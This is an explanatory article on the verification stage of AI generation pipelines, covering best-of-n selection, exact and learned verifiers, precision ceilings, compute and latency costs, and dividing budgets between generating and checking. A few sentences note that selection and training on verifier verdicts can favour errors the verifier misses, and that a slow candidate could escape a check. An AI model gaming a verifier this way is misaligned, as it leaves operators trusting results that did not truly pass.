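# Designing the verification stage of a generation pipeline: cost, latency and resistance to exploitation

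## What a verification stage does and the two ways it fails

A verification stage is the part of an AI system that checks a model's answers and decides which one the user receives. Systems need one because a language model that attempts the same task several times tends to produce different answers, some right and some wrong. Developers can have the model write several answers and use the verification stage to pick the best. This method is common in programming, mathematics and formal proof, where a finished answer can be checked. Developers also use the same checks in training, where the results serve as the reward from which a model learns.

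The *generator* is the model that produces outputs. A *candidate* is one output for a task, before anything has accepted it. A *verifier* is any program, model or person that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate. *Best-of-n* means generating n candidates and releasing the one that the verifier rates highest.

### One task and sixteen programs

In one bug-fixing pipeline, a generator reads a bug report and the code from an open-source project and writes 16 patches, each a complete attempt at a repair. A verifier examines them and the system submits one. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tests this procedure on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues in which hidden tests decide whether a patch works. The generator was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a small open-weight model. At least one of its 16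 patches worked on 65.6% of the problems. A patch picked at random worked on 39.6%, and the best verifier in the comparison picked a working patch on 54.2%.

A perfect choice would therefore have scored 26 points higher than a random one, and the verifier achieved a little over half of that gain. On about 11% of the problems, the batch contained a working patch but the system submitted a broken one. On another 34%, no patch worked, so no verifier could have helped.

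*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) measured the same two losses with a newer generator, GPT-5.4 nano. One attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, eight attempts included a correct patch on 79.0%, and a procedure in which models criticised and compared the patches reached 76.4%. Generating more candidates makes a batch without any correct answer rarer, but it does not make a correct answer easier to recognise. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with a simple case in which all but one of M possible answers are acceptable, and the generator draws each with equal probability whichever one is bad. For large M nearly every candidate is acceptable, yet the draws give no information about which answer is bad, however many there are. That information has to come from another source, such as a test run or a reviewer with relevant knowledge.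 When the researchers kept one set of patches fixed and gave the selector more information about the code repository, the share of the possible gain that it recovered rose from 24% to 40%.

### Kinds of verifier

A compiler takes the text of a program and, without running it, returns either a runnable program or a list of errors. A test runs the candidate on a given input, compares the output with an expected result, and returns pass or fail. This requires an environment with the right libraries and files. A proof checker takes a mathematical statement and a candidate proof, both in a formal language, and returns acceptance or an error. In Lean, a widely used example, a component called the kernel does the final checking. All of these are *exact checks*, meaning that fixed rules determine the verdict.

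A *learned verifier* is a trained model. One kind, the *outcome reward model*, takes in the task and a finished candidate and returns a number after one forward pass (one run of the input through the network). Developers usually read the number as an estimate of how likely the candidate is to be correct. Another kind, the *generative verifier*, takes the same input but writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so it needs a forward pass for every word or word fragment. The best verifier in the 16-patch experiment was a variant of the generative verifier. One model explored the repository and wrote a checklist of requirements, each weighted from 1 to 3. A second model marked every item yes or no for each patch, and the patch's score was the weighted share of yes marks.

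*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) sorts verifiers into four groups: heuristic ones that apply hand-written rules, discriminative ones that return a score, generative ones, and symbolic ones that translate reasoning into logic or code. It also separates verifiers that check only the finished answer from process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. Hand-written rules take little compute, but they fail easily when an answer is written in an unexpected form. For example, a rule that compares text will reject "120 minutes" where the answer key has "2 hours".

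The last kind of verifier is a human reader, who reads a candidate in context and returns a decision, often with reasons. People notice things that no test covers. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches. It found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the automated tests. Some of the rejected patches had real faults and others were merely badly written. But the maintainers, who did not know who had written each patch, also accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that the projects had merged years before. METR corrected its estimate for this inconsistency. The AI patches came from models of 2024 and 2025, so the proportion may well differ for current ones.

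Best-of-n with a learned verifier goes back to Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. At OpenAI, they collected 8,500 school mathematics problems and trained a generator on them for only two passes, because longer training made its solutions too alike. They sampled 100 solutions per training problem, labelled each by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model to predict the label. For a new problem, the system again generated 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest score. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Nichols and colleagues had already used sampling and ranking for storytelling in 2020, and a separate group published a similar method for mathematics at the same time as Cobbe and colleagues. Solutions that reached the right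 answer through faulty reasoning were labelled correct, so the verifier learned from some mislabelled examples.

### Measuring a verifier and choosing a candidate

*Coverage* is the probability that at least one of n candidates is correct. If each candidate is independently correct with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage as the share of problems that at least one sample solved, and found that it kept growing as the number of samples increased by four orders of magnitude. The formula holds for a single task, but it overestimates coverage when p is an average over tasks of varying difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of a model with an average success rate of 27% on problems from the MATH benchmark. Ten tries would give 96% coverage if all the problems were equally hard,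 but the actual figure is 61% because the model almost never solves about a third of them.

Three further quantities describe the verifier. The *true-accept rate* is the share of correct candidates that it accepts, and the *false-accept rate* is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. *Precision* is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Suppose that 4 of the 16 programs are correct and 12 are wrong, and that the verifier accepts 3 of the correct ones and 3 of the wrong ones. Its true-accept rate is 75% and its false-accept rate is 25%, but its precision is only 50% because wrong programs outnumber correct ones three to one. Drawing more candidates from the same generator does not change precision, so precision caps success however large the batch is.

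Real verifiers show the same pattern. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined six verifiers for GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics processors. The audit checked whether each kernel computed the right result, did the work itself where the task forbade ready-made libraries, and reported a speed that covered all of the work. Among the accepted kernels on which the audit reached a verdict, 52% to 67% were faulty, yet each verifier wrongly rejected only 5% to 12% of the clean kernels. The collection included specially constructed control cases, so these percentages are not estimates of everyday precision, but they show that a verifier can accept most good candidates even when most of what it accepts is faulty.

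The literature confusingly uses "false positive rate" for two of these quantities. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied short programming tasks from the HumanEval benchmark, using its original tests as the verifier and a much larger test set to determine which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, a larger share were wrong when the generator was weak. Iyengar used the same data but measured the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests, which was 1.5% for a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% for GPT-4o. The two results are compatible. A strong model makes few mistakes, but those are probably close enough to correct that they often pass, while a weak model writes so few correct programs that the small fraction of its wrong programs that pass still makes up much of what passes.

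After the verifier has judged the candidates, the system needs a rule for choosing which one to release. It can pick at random from the accepted candidates, releasing nothing if there are none, or it can release the candidate with the highest score. In the example where the verifier accepts three correct and three wrong programs, a random pick succeeds half the time. Picking the highest score succeeds only if a correct program has that score, so it depends on how reliable the verifier's highest scores are. This second rule always releases a program, even when all 16 in the batch are wrong.

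Neither the top-score rule nor the accept-or-reject rule is better on every task. Iyengar compared them on answers from the same generator. The top-score rule used a score that combines many weak verifiers, and the accept-or-reject rule used language models as judges. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the top-score rule gave a correct answer 86–93% of the time, against about 81% with the judges, but on the science questions of GPQA it did so only about 43% of the time, against 46–49% with a single judge call.

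### Sound rejection and sound acceptance

A check has *sound rejection* if it rejects only incorrect candidates, which means its true-accept rate is 100%. It has *sound acceptance* if it accepts only correct candidates, which means its false-accept rate is zero.

A test can have sound rejection without sound acceptance. For example, a test of a sorting function might give it the list 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3. A function that returns anything else is wrong. A function that passes may be correct, but it may also fail on an empty list or on repeated numbers, or return 1, 2, 3 whatever the input.

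| Verifier | Its "no" is always right if | Its "yes" is always right if |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | the task requires code that builds with this compiler and these settings | the only question is whether the program builds |
| Tests | they demand nothing beyond the task and give the same result on every run | they cover every case that matters, which is rare |
| Proof checker | the check did not stop for lack of time or memory | the kernel is correct and the formal statement is the intended one |
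| Learned verifier | no such condition is known | no such condition is known |
| Human reader | no such condition is known | no such condition is known |

Like the compiler and the tests, most of the checks that engineers call sound and light on compute are more reliable when they reject a candidate than when they accept one. Type checks, format checks and quick runs on small inputs can discard candidates without losing a good one, but passing them is weak grounds for release. Never rejecting a good candidate is worthless alone, as is never accepting a bad one, because a check can achieve the first by accepting everything and the second by rejecting everything.

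The conditions in the table often fail in practice, most clearly for tests. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that OpenAI audited the problems models often failed, about 28% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject working programs. METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one issue. These findings differ less than they seem to, because OpenAI chose the problems most likely to have faulty tests and METR's sample was very small. A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Some of its tests require details that the task never mentioned, and others check so little that incomplete fixes pass.

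Tests and checks that a model writes are less dependable still. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write a checking program for each of 222 tasks, then ran the programs on hidden valid and invalid solutions. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79–96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21–70% of the valid ones. In the records that the researchers examined closely, around nine in ten wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. In one bank-card task, the program allowed only operations on a fixed list, and the model had left off a harmless query that the task permitted. The program rejected all nine valid solutions.

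Proof checkers are the main example of sound acceptance. Stroebl and colleagues treat them as verifiers that never accept an incorrect proof, and consider wrongful rejections, such as when a check runs out of time, a smaller problem because the system can generate another proof. The guarantee covers only the statement as written, so Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that it is the statement someone meant to prove (Lean Language Reference, *Validating a Lean Proof*).

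### A stage that is too slow and a stage that lets errors through

A verification stage can fail by being too slow or expensive. If a generator writes a program every second and each program takes a minute to test, the operator must buy more machines, make users wait or leave some programs unchecked. Raghavendra and colleagues name preparing a separate, isolated environment for each task as a main obstacle to checking code by running it. Human review takes even longer than running tests.

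The stage can also fail by selecting for errors that the verifier misses, even if nobody intends this. In a batch of 16 candidates, the verifier rejects the wrong ones it can recognise, so the errors that reach users are concentrated among those it cannot. A larger batch is more likely to contain such an error. Cobbe and colleagues found that results improved up to about 400 candidates per problem and then declined, an early case of what researchers now call over-optimisation. If the verdicts also serve as a training reward, the generator can learn to produce these errors.

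Measures against one failure tend to worsen the other. Checks that do not run the code need no execution environment, but they can respond to surface features such as style. Verifiers that return only a score use less compute than those that write out reasoning, but they seem to perform worse when there are many candidates. In *SWE-Lego* (2026), the two types performed about equally with few candidates. As candidates were added, the score-only verifier stopped improving while the reasoning verifier continued, and the gap reached 2.8 percentage points at 16 candidates. *SWE-World* (2026) reports a larger gap at eight candidates, with 68.2% of problems solved using a reasoning verifier and about 59.5% using two score-only verifiers, though the score-only verifiers came from other developers and differed in more than their type.

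However, using more computation does not reliably produce a better verdict. In the 16-patch experiment, one method had a model explore the repository, write tests and run them on every patch. This method chose a working patch on 49.0% of the problems, slightly less often than a model that only read the issue and the patch (50.2%).

A stricter verifier can make a system generate more candidates. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyse a system that generates candidates one at a time until the verifier accepts one. If the verifier accepts a share s of candidates, the system needs 1/s candidates on average. That is fewer than three per task if the verifier accepts 6 in 16, and fifty if it accepts 1 in 50. If the batch size is fixed, a strict verifier instead leaves some tasks without an answer. Li and colleagues used their own audit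 to decide which GPU kernels to release for 232 tasks. It released 62 kernels, of which at most two were unsafe, and nothing for the other 73% of tasks. The six existing verifiers released a kernel for 40% to 91% of the tasks, but between 15% and 41% of those kernels were unsafe.

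## What verification costs in compute and waiting time

Verification uses machine time and makes the user wait, and the two amounts can differ widely. Checking 16 candidates for half a second each uses eight seconds of machine time. The user waits all eight seconds if one machine runs the checks, but only half a second if 16 machines run them in parallel.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives a simple account of the compute that one request uses:

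total cost ≈ k × (Cₚ + Cᵥ) + Cₒ

Here k is the number of candidates, Cₚ the cost of generating one, Cᵥ the cost of checking one, and Cₒ the cost of coordinating the work. Each extra candidate has to be both generated and checked, and Cᵥ depends on the verifier.

| Verifier | Cost of checking one candidate |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | reading the task and the candidate once |
| Generative verifier | reading them and writing out the reasoning, often thousands of words, times the number of verdicts per candidate |
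| Tests | starting an environment, then running the program |
| Process reward model that guides generation | one call after every step |

Candidate programs for the same task can share a test environment, which spreads the start-up time and compute across them. But a program that alters files can then change the next program's result.

### Why reading costs less than writing

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or word fragments. When a model reads, the chip can process the tokens together because they are all available at the start. When it writes, each token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to produce them one at a time. For every new token, the chip fetches the model's parameters from memory again and does only a little arithmetic with them. According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), arithmetic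 speed often limits reading, while memory speed limits writing. *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that the Qwen3 model moves roughly 100 times more data per arithmetic operation when it writes than when it reads.

The difference shrinks when a chip processes many requests at once, because each fetch of the parameters then serves all of them. *SPAD* (2025) found that arithmetic speed starts to limit writing when batches are large, and that memory speed starts to limit reading when the input is very short. Long written reasoning is a disadvantage for a verifier because it raises the share of time the chip spends writing, as *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) observed for reasoning models in general.

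Commercial prices show the same gap. Anthropic lists *Claude Fable 5.2* at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. If this model checks 16 candidates, reading 4,000 tokens and writing 3,000 for each, the reading costs $0.51 in total and the writing costs $1.92.

Gong and Chen (2026), in *Reading Decisions Before Spans*, measured how much time a verifier spends on unneeded output. Their verifier, a model with 2 billion parameters, compares a coding assistant's report with the evidence and lists every unsupported statement. Its output always opens with the same seven tokens, and the eighth shows whether the list is empty. Checking 2,015 reports took 446 seconds when the model wrote the full list and 99 seconds when it stopped at the eighth token. When Gong and Chen supplied the seven fixed tokens as input, the model wrote only one token and the time fell to 68 seconds. Accuracy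 barely changed. In the full run, the model wrote only about 1% of the tokens it processed, but writing them took most of the time.

The second of these savings depends on the serving software. With software that speeds up writing, supplying the seven tokens saved 27% when the system handled one report at a time, but only 7% when it handled up to eight. A customer who pays by the token would also save little, because the total number of tokens fell by less than 1%.

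### A score or a written verdict

A written verdict may be more accurate than a score, but the compute used to write it could generate more candidates instead. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two under equal budgets. A 32-billion-parameter model generated up to 128 solutions to each problem from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students. The score-only verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter outcome reward model. The researchers trained it on solutions from ten models to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. They removed the long reasoning from each solution, so the verifier read only the final write-up. The generative verifier was Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter model.

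With 32 candidates, releasing the one the verifier scored highest gave a correct answer 60.8% of the time. Ignoring the verifier and releasing the most common answer raised this to 66.6%. Rules that combined verifier scores with how common each answer was did best. One of them averages the scores of all the candidates that reached the same answer and subtracts a penalty, which is larger for answers that few candidates reached. It was correct 69.1% of the time. This rule works for mathematics because solutions that agree end in the same number. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so the rule cannot be applied directly to code.

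The costs were far apart:

| Work on 32 candidates | Arithmetic operations | Seconds on one H100 graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| Generating them | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 |
| Scoring each once | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.66 |
| Written verdicts | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ (one each) | 3,424 (two each) |

At a budget of 13.8 minutes per problem, scoring combined with voting was 15.3 percentage points more accurate than generative verification. Much of this gap comes from how long generative verification takes. Generating one candidate and having Heimdall check it twice takes 825 seconds, nearly the whole budget, so the generative system had no other candidates to choose from. In the same time, the scoring system could generate and score 16 candidates. At 15.7 minutes, enough for the generative system to handle four candidates, the gap was 2.8 points, and beyond 22.5 minutes generative verification was more accurate.

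The comparison also mixes the effects of method and size, because Heimdall writes out its verdicts and is about 21 times larger than the score-only verifier. Heimdall needed 76 times as much arithmetic, and its size probably accounts for most of that. A small generative verifier would have narrowed the gap in compute, though perhaps with worse verdicts. Montgomery and colleagues do show that a small score-only verifier adds almost no compute, so a system that already votes on its answers risks little by adding one.

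### Verifiers that read the generator's internal state

An outcome reward model processes text that the generator has already processed. While writing, the generator computes a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, which contains some information about whether the solution is going well. A verifier that takes these hidden states as input can avoid processing the text again.

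Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, built a verifier with only 2 million parameters. It takes the generator's hidden state at the end of each reasoning step and turns the sequence into a score. They trained it on 64 solutions per problem from the same generator, labelled by their final answers. When choosing among eight candidates on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it nearly matched a process reward model with 7 billion parameters and used roughly 100,000 times less arithmetic per candidate. The larger verifier still did better on harder problems, especially those from AIME.

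The advantage came from the hidden states. A verifier of similar size that read only the text picked a correct solution for 82.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 86.3% for the one that read hidden states. Among solutions to the same problem, the text verifier ranked correct ones above wrong ones barely more often than chance.

Image generation has more to gain from faster verification, because some generators are so fast that checking takes a large share of the total time. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) reports a verifier that took almost as long per image as the generator's 800 milliseconds. Normally the generator turns its internal representation into pixels, and the verifier converts those pixels into its own representation. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues, 2026) removes both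 conversions. Its verifier takes a hidden state from partway through the generator as input, so a rejected image doesn't have to be finished.

With the faster verifier, generating and checking one candidate took 102 milliseconds, 63% less than the 277 milliseconds with the standard one. Choosing the best of six took 767 milliseconds instead of 1,662. That saving was smaller, at 54%, probably because the system still has to finish the winning image. Under a limit of 550 milliseconds, the faster verifier could compare four images and the standard one only two, which raised the score on a benchmark of image accuracy from 75.4% to 78.1%. Under a limit of 1,650 milliseconds, the faster verifier's score was only half a point higher.

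These verifiers need access to the generator's internals, which a company using a model through an online service usually does not have. A verifier like Li and Zhu's also needs new training data whenever the operator changes the generator. *CLUE* (2025) avoids training by comparing a candidate's hidden states with those from earlier attempts.

### How often to check during generation

A system can also call the verifier before the candidates are complete and drop the weak ones. In *beam search*, the generator writes one step of several continuations, the verifier scores them, and the system keeps the best few and repeats the process. Best-of-n checks the candidates only once, at the end. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) observed in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* that checking after every step was often redundant. More than half of the score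 changes over two steps were smaller than 1% of the score's range, while verification took up a growing share of the waiting time.

Their algorithm, Variable Granularity Search, has a setting g for the number of steps between checks. In each cycle the verifier scores B₁ × B₂ partial candidates and keeps the best B₁. The generator extends each survivor by g − 1 steps and then writes B₂ alternatives for the next step. For a solution of L steps, this requires:

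- B₁ × B₂ × L/g verifier calls
- B₁ × (g − 1 + B₂) × L/g generated steps

With B₁ = B₂ = 4 and a 12-step solution, checking after every step requires 192 verifier calls and 192 generated steps. Checking after every third step requires 64 calls and 96 generated steps. Fewer steps are generated because the generator extends four survivors between checks instead of sixteen candidates. In the experiments, the reduction in generated steps accounted for most of the saving.

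On MATH-500, with 64 candidates per problem and the checking interval g chosen on a separate set of problems, the algorithm reached 90.1% accuracy. Beam search reached 87.0% and best-of-n 87.6%, and both used about twice as much arithmetic. The best interval varied by model and task. A strong mathematics model did best with a check every three steps, while a smaller general-purpose model needed one after each step. Harder problems in MATH-500 needed more frequent checks, but on AIME, which is harder still, less frequent checks often did better when the budget was large. Developers would have to measure the best interval for their own models and tasks.

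Checking less often can lengthen the total wait if it leads to more rounds of generation. *CoVeR* (2026) studied systems that answer questions through repeated rounds of search, with a verifier deciding whether to continue. If verification takes V seconds per question and the generator takes r seconds in each of L rounds, verification takes up V/(V + rL) of the total time. On one dataset, V was 1.82 seconds and L was 4.69, so verification takes 61% of the time if a round lasts a quarter of a second, but 9% if it lasts four seconds. Skipping the less useful checks cut V to 0.50 seconds but added 0.29 rounds on average. If rounds last longer than about 4.6 seconds, the added rounds take more time than the skipped checks save. At 7 seconds per round, the closest available estimate for a real system, the total wait would rise by about 2%.

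### How many machines a stage needs

An operator serving many users can estimate the machines required with one multiplication:

busy workers = requests per second × candidates per request × seconds per check

A worker is a machine, or part of one, that handles one check at a time. With 10 requests per second and 16 candidates per request, 160 checks start every second. If each check takes 0.5 seconds, 80 workers are busy on average. If a quick filter runs first and passes a quarter of the candidates, only 40 full checks start every second, and they occupy 20 workers. At 0.01 seconds per candidate, the filter itself occupies fewer than two. The filter reduces total machine time as long as it takes less than 0.375 seconds per candidate, because it saves that much full-check time per candidate on average.

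Under the same rule, Montgomery and colleagues' timings for 16 candidates imply that generating answers to 10 mathematics problems per second would occupy about 7,800 graphics processors. Scoring the candidates would occupy eight more, and writing two verdicts on each would occupy another 18,000. A real service would need fewer processors for each task because it could combine work from different users, but scoring would still take less compute than writing verdicts.

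Eighty workers would not be enough for the first example, because 80 covers only the average load. Requests arrive unevenly, and workers can't use earlier idle time to handle a later burst. With 100 workers, the stage can finish 200 checks per second while 160 arrive, so it clears a backlog of 80 checks in two seconds. With 84 workers, it can finish 168 per second, so the same backlog takes ten seconds to clear, and more bursts arrive in the meantime. Near full load, a small increase in traffic uses up most of the spare capacity that shrinks the queue. In the simplest textbook model, with one worker and random arrivals and durations, the average time from arrival to verdict is the average length of a check divided by the fraction of time the worker is idle. If checks average half a second, a verdict takes an average of one second when the worker is busy half the time, five seconds at 90%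 and fifty at 99%.

A system that needs all 16 verdicts before it can choose a candidate also has to wait for the slowest check. Suppose that 5% of checks take 10 seconds instead of 0.5. The chance that at least one of 16 is slow is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, so more than half of the users wait 10 seconds even if no check has to queue. A system that releases the highest-scoring candidate has to wait for the last check or ignore it, while a system that accepts or rejects each candidate can release the first one that passes and cancel the other checks.

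### Batching, caching and overlapping

*Batching* means running several candidates through a model together. In Montgomery and colleagues' timings, generating four solutions took 288 seconds, only 15 seconds more than generating one. Beyond eight solutions, each doubling of the number nearly doubled the time, which suggests that the processor had little capacity left. A verifier can easily batch the candidates from a single request because they arrive close together. Waiting for other users' requests to fill a larger batch uses the processor more efficiently but delays the earliest requests.

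Candidates for the same task also share a long opening text, such as the instructions, the problem and perhaps a code repository. A *prefix cache* stores the model's intermediate results for that text, so the model reads it once and then only what differs. The shared text has to come first in the input. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache, a fortieth of the normal price, and 1.25 times the normal price to store a text for five minutes. Reading a 20,000-token repository 16 times would cost $2.56 without the cache and about $0.26 with it. The system has to let the first call store the text before it sends the others, or they will all be charged at full price.

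In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) used the same idea to check one output against many rules. Their verifier reads the conversation and the output once, then evaluates each rule in a separate branch that cannot access the others, so adding a rule doesn't change the other verdicts. A model with 4 billion parameters checked 1,000 rules against about 4,000 tokens of text in 1.81 seconds on one H100. It returns only yes, no or not applicable for each rule, so it avoids generating long answers as well as rereading the text. *Parallel Prefix Verification for Speculative Generation* (2026) applies a related method to unfinished answers. It judges a draft at many possible stopping points in roughly one reading, instead of rereading the draft for each one.

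Checks can also run while the generator is still working. This is straightforward when they use different hardware, such as CPUs for tests and GPUs for the generator, but harder when two models share a chip. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) tested a system that keeps extending candidates while it waits for the verifier's scores, so that the ones it selects are already further along. With a beam size of four, this raised the number of active candidates per request from about three to six. The overlap shortened the wait when few users were active but lengthened it with more than eight simultaneous requests, because the extra candidates competed for the same processor and frequent verifier calls interrupted the generator. An operator could switch the overlap off when the system is busy.

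Stopping weak candidates early reduces both generation and checking, but scores for unfinished reasoning are less reliable. Models that reason at length often make a mistake and then correct it. Li and Zhu found that their verifier ranked solutions better when it used only the hidden states from the final answer and ignored those from the reasoning. For one generator, the chance that the verifier ranked a correct solution above a wrong one rose from 67% to 88%. A system that stops candidates based on an early score will therefore discard some that would have ended up correct.

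### Time limits

Each candidate affects how long its check takes. A program can loop forever, a proof can require an enormous calculation, and a long answer takes a model longer to read. Slow checks often happen by accident, but a user can also cause them deliberately to tie up the system. In the example where 5% of checks take 10 seconds, the average check lasts 0.975 seconds instead of 0.5, and the number of busy workers rises from 80 to 156. A limit of two seconds per check reduces the number of busy workers to 92.

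Resource limits protect the system by rejecting candidates that take too long to check, but some of those candidates are correct. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, tested language models on 492 open conjectures about integer sequences and accepted only proofs that passed a checker called SafeVerify. Adamczewski also ran one model's submissions through a second checker, Comparator, which accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it reached its resource limits. Comparator accepted 144 of that model's results in all, so SafeVerify's limits had excluded slightly more than 1% of them. The share could be larger where proofs are longer or limits are tighter.

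Running out of time during verification is not evidence that a candidate is wrong, so a system can record the candidate as undecided and retry it with a higher limit if no other candidate passes. It should never release an undecided candidate as if it had passed, because a candidate could then avoid the check by being slow. Without limits on memory and on each user's total checking time, a user can exhaust the machine's memory or send many candidates that each stay just below the time limit.

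The time limit for a check should start when the check begins. If it starts when the candidate joins the queue, one user's slow candidates can cause the system to reject another user's good ones. A limit in seconds still makes the result depend on how busy the machine is, so the same proof may pass on one run and fail on another. Limiting the number of computational steps instead makes the result repeatable, but the operator then also needs a generous limit in seconds as a fallback.

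## Dividing a fixed budget between generating and verifying

A system with a fixed amount of compute per task can use it to generate more candidates, which raises coverage, or to judge them better, which makes the system more likely to release a correct one. Iyengar derived a formula that combines the two effects for systems that pick at random from the candidates the verifier accepts.

### The success formula

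Let p be the probability that a candidate is correct, t the verifier's true-accept rate and f its false-accept rate. Then:

- a = tp is the probability that a candidate is correct and the verifier accepts it.
- s = a + f(1 − p) is the probability that the verifier accepts a candidate, whether correct or wrong.

The verifier rejects all n candidates with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Each accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s, and so is a random pick from several of them. Multiplying the two gives:

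success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

As n grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches a/s, which is the precision ceiling.

Suppose the generator is right one time in five (p = 0.2) and the verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones. Then a is 0.18 and s is 0.26. The last column shows the same system with a verifier that accepts only 2% of wrong candidates.

| Candidates | Coverage | Success with f = 0.1 | Success with f = 0.02 |
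|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| 4 | 59% | 48% | 53% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% | 89% |
| No limit | 100% | 69% | 92% |

With 16 candidates, the first system almost always generates at least one correct answer, but it releases a correct answer only 69% of the time. Generating more candidates would add less than a percentage point.

The ceiling depends on p and the ratio f/t, so halving the false-accept rate raises the ceiling as much as doubling the true-accept rate. In the example, raising the true-accept rate from 90% to its maximum of 100% would lift the ceiling only from 69% to 71%, whereas cutting the false-accept rate from 10% to 2% would lift it to 92%.

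With a single candidate, success is tp, which can't exceed p because the verifier can only release or withhold that candidate. In Iyengar's test on SWE-bench Verified, single patches from a coding agent solved 32.5% of the issues. When a language model judged each patch and the system withheld those that scored below 0.5, success fell to 25.1%, because the filter discarded about 23% of the working patches. The formula counts a broken patch and no patch equally as failures, so withholding may still be right where a broken patch does more harm.

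Like the coverage formula, this one holds for a single task with independent candidates. If the generator keeps producing near-copies of one answer, extra candidates help less than the formula predicts.

### What a better verifier is worth

The formula also shows when a more accurate verifier is worth its share of the budget. Suppose that, of the two verifiers in the table, the one with 10% false accepts uses almost none of the budget, while the one with 2% uses as much per candidate as generation does. Choosing the more accurate verifier then halves the number of candidates the system can generate and check.

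| Budget, in generated candidates | Success with the cheap verifier | Success with the accurate verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63% (8 candidates) | 53% (4 candidates) |
| 12 | 67% (12 candidates) | 67% (6 candidates) |
| 16 | 69% (16 candidates) | 76% (8 candidates) |
| 32 | 69% (32 candidates) | 89% (16 candidates) |

With a small budget, the system fails mainly because none of its candidates is correct, so it should generate more. Once the budget is large enough that extra candidates no longer improve the results from a cheap verifier, the money is better spent on a more accurate one. The budget at which both options are equally good depends on p, t, f and the prices, and a developer rarely knows p, t and f in advance.

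### Planning from a small labelled pilot

Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, estimates these quantities from a pilot. The generators write a few dozen candidates for each of a set of tasks with known answers, and the verifier judges them. SPLIT uses the counts to estimate how much the tasks vary in difficulty, how often the verifier errs and how often different generators fail on the same tasks. It then applies the formula to every combination of generators, candidate numbers and verifier settings that fits the budget, and picks the one with the highest predicted success.

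Iyengar tested SPLIT on publicly released data, without generating new answers. The data covered mathematics, science questions, programming and software repair, and the verifiers included unit tests, reward models and language models acting as judges. In the planning experiments, Iyengar usually gave SPLIT 32 candidates per task on half of the tasks and scored its plan on the other half. The measure was *regret*, the number of percentage points by which a plan falls short of the best one in hindsight.

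In each setting, some version of SPLIT came within 0.02 to 0.8 points of the best plan. Every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points somewhere:

- Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH. At the smallest budgets, the rule could not afford even one candidate from a 70-billion-parameter model, so it submitted nothing. SPLIT bought three candidates from an 8-billion-parameter model instead and solved 36% of the problems.
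- Asking a judge once per candidate was nearly ideal on MATH-500 but lost 2.6 points on GPQA, where further calls helped.
- A fixed acceptance threshold of 0.5 lost 2.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. SPLIT used no verifier for one patch, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one from four upwards.

The small regrets depend on choosing the right version of SPLIT. On SWE-bench, a version that assumed the verifier was equally accurate on every issue lost 2.4 points, almost as much as the fixed threshold. The verifier was more lenient on easy issues, and a version that allowed for this lost only 0.3 points. The verifier was simulated for the MATH result but real for code, science questions and software repair.

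SPLIT can choose a good plan even when its forecasts are poor, because it only has to rank the options. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, its largest forecasting errors averaged 3.2 to 8.5 points, depending on the budget. Most of that error affected every option equally, so its plans were only 0.2 to 1.2 points short of the best.

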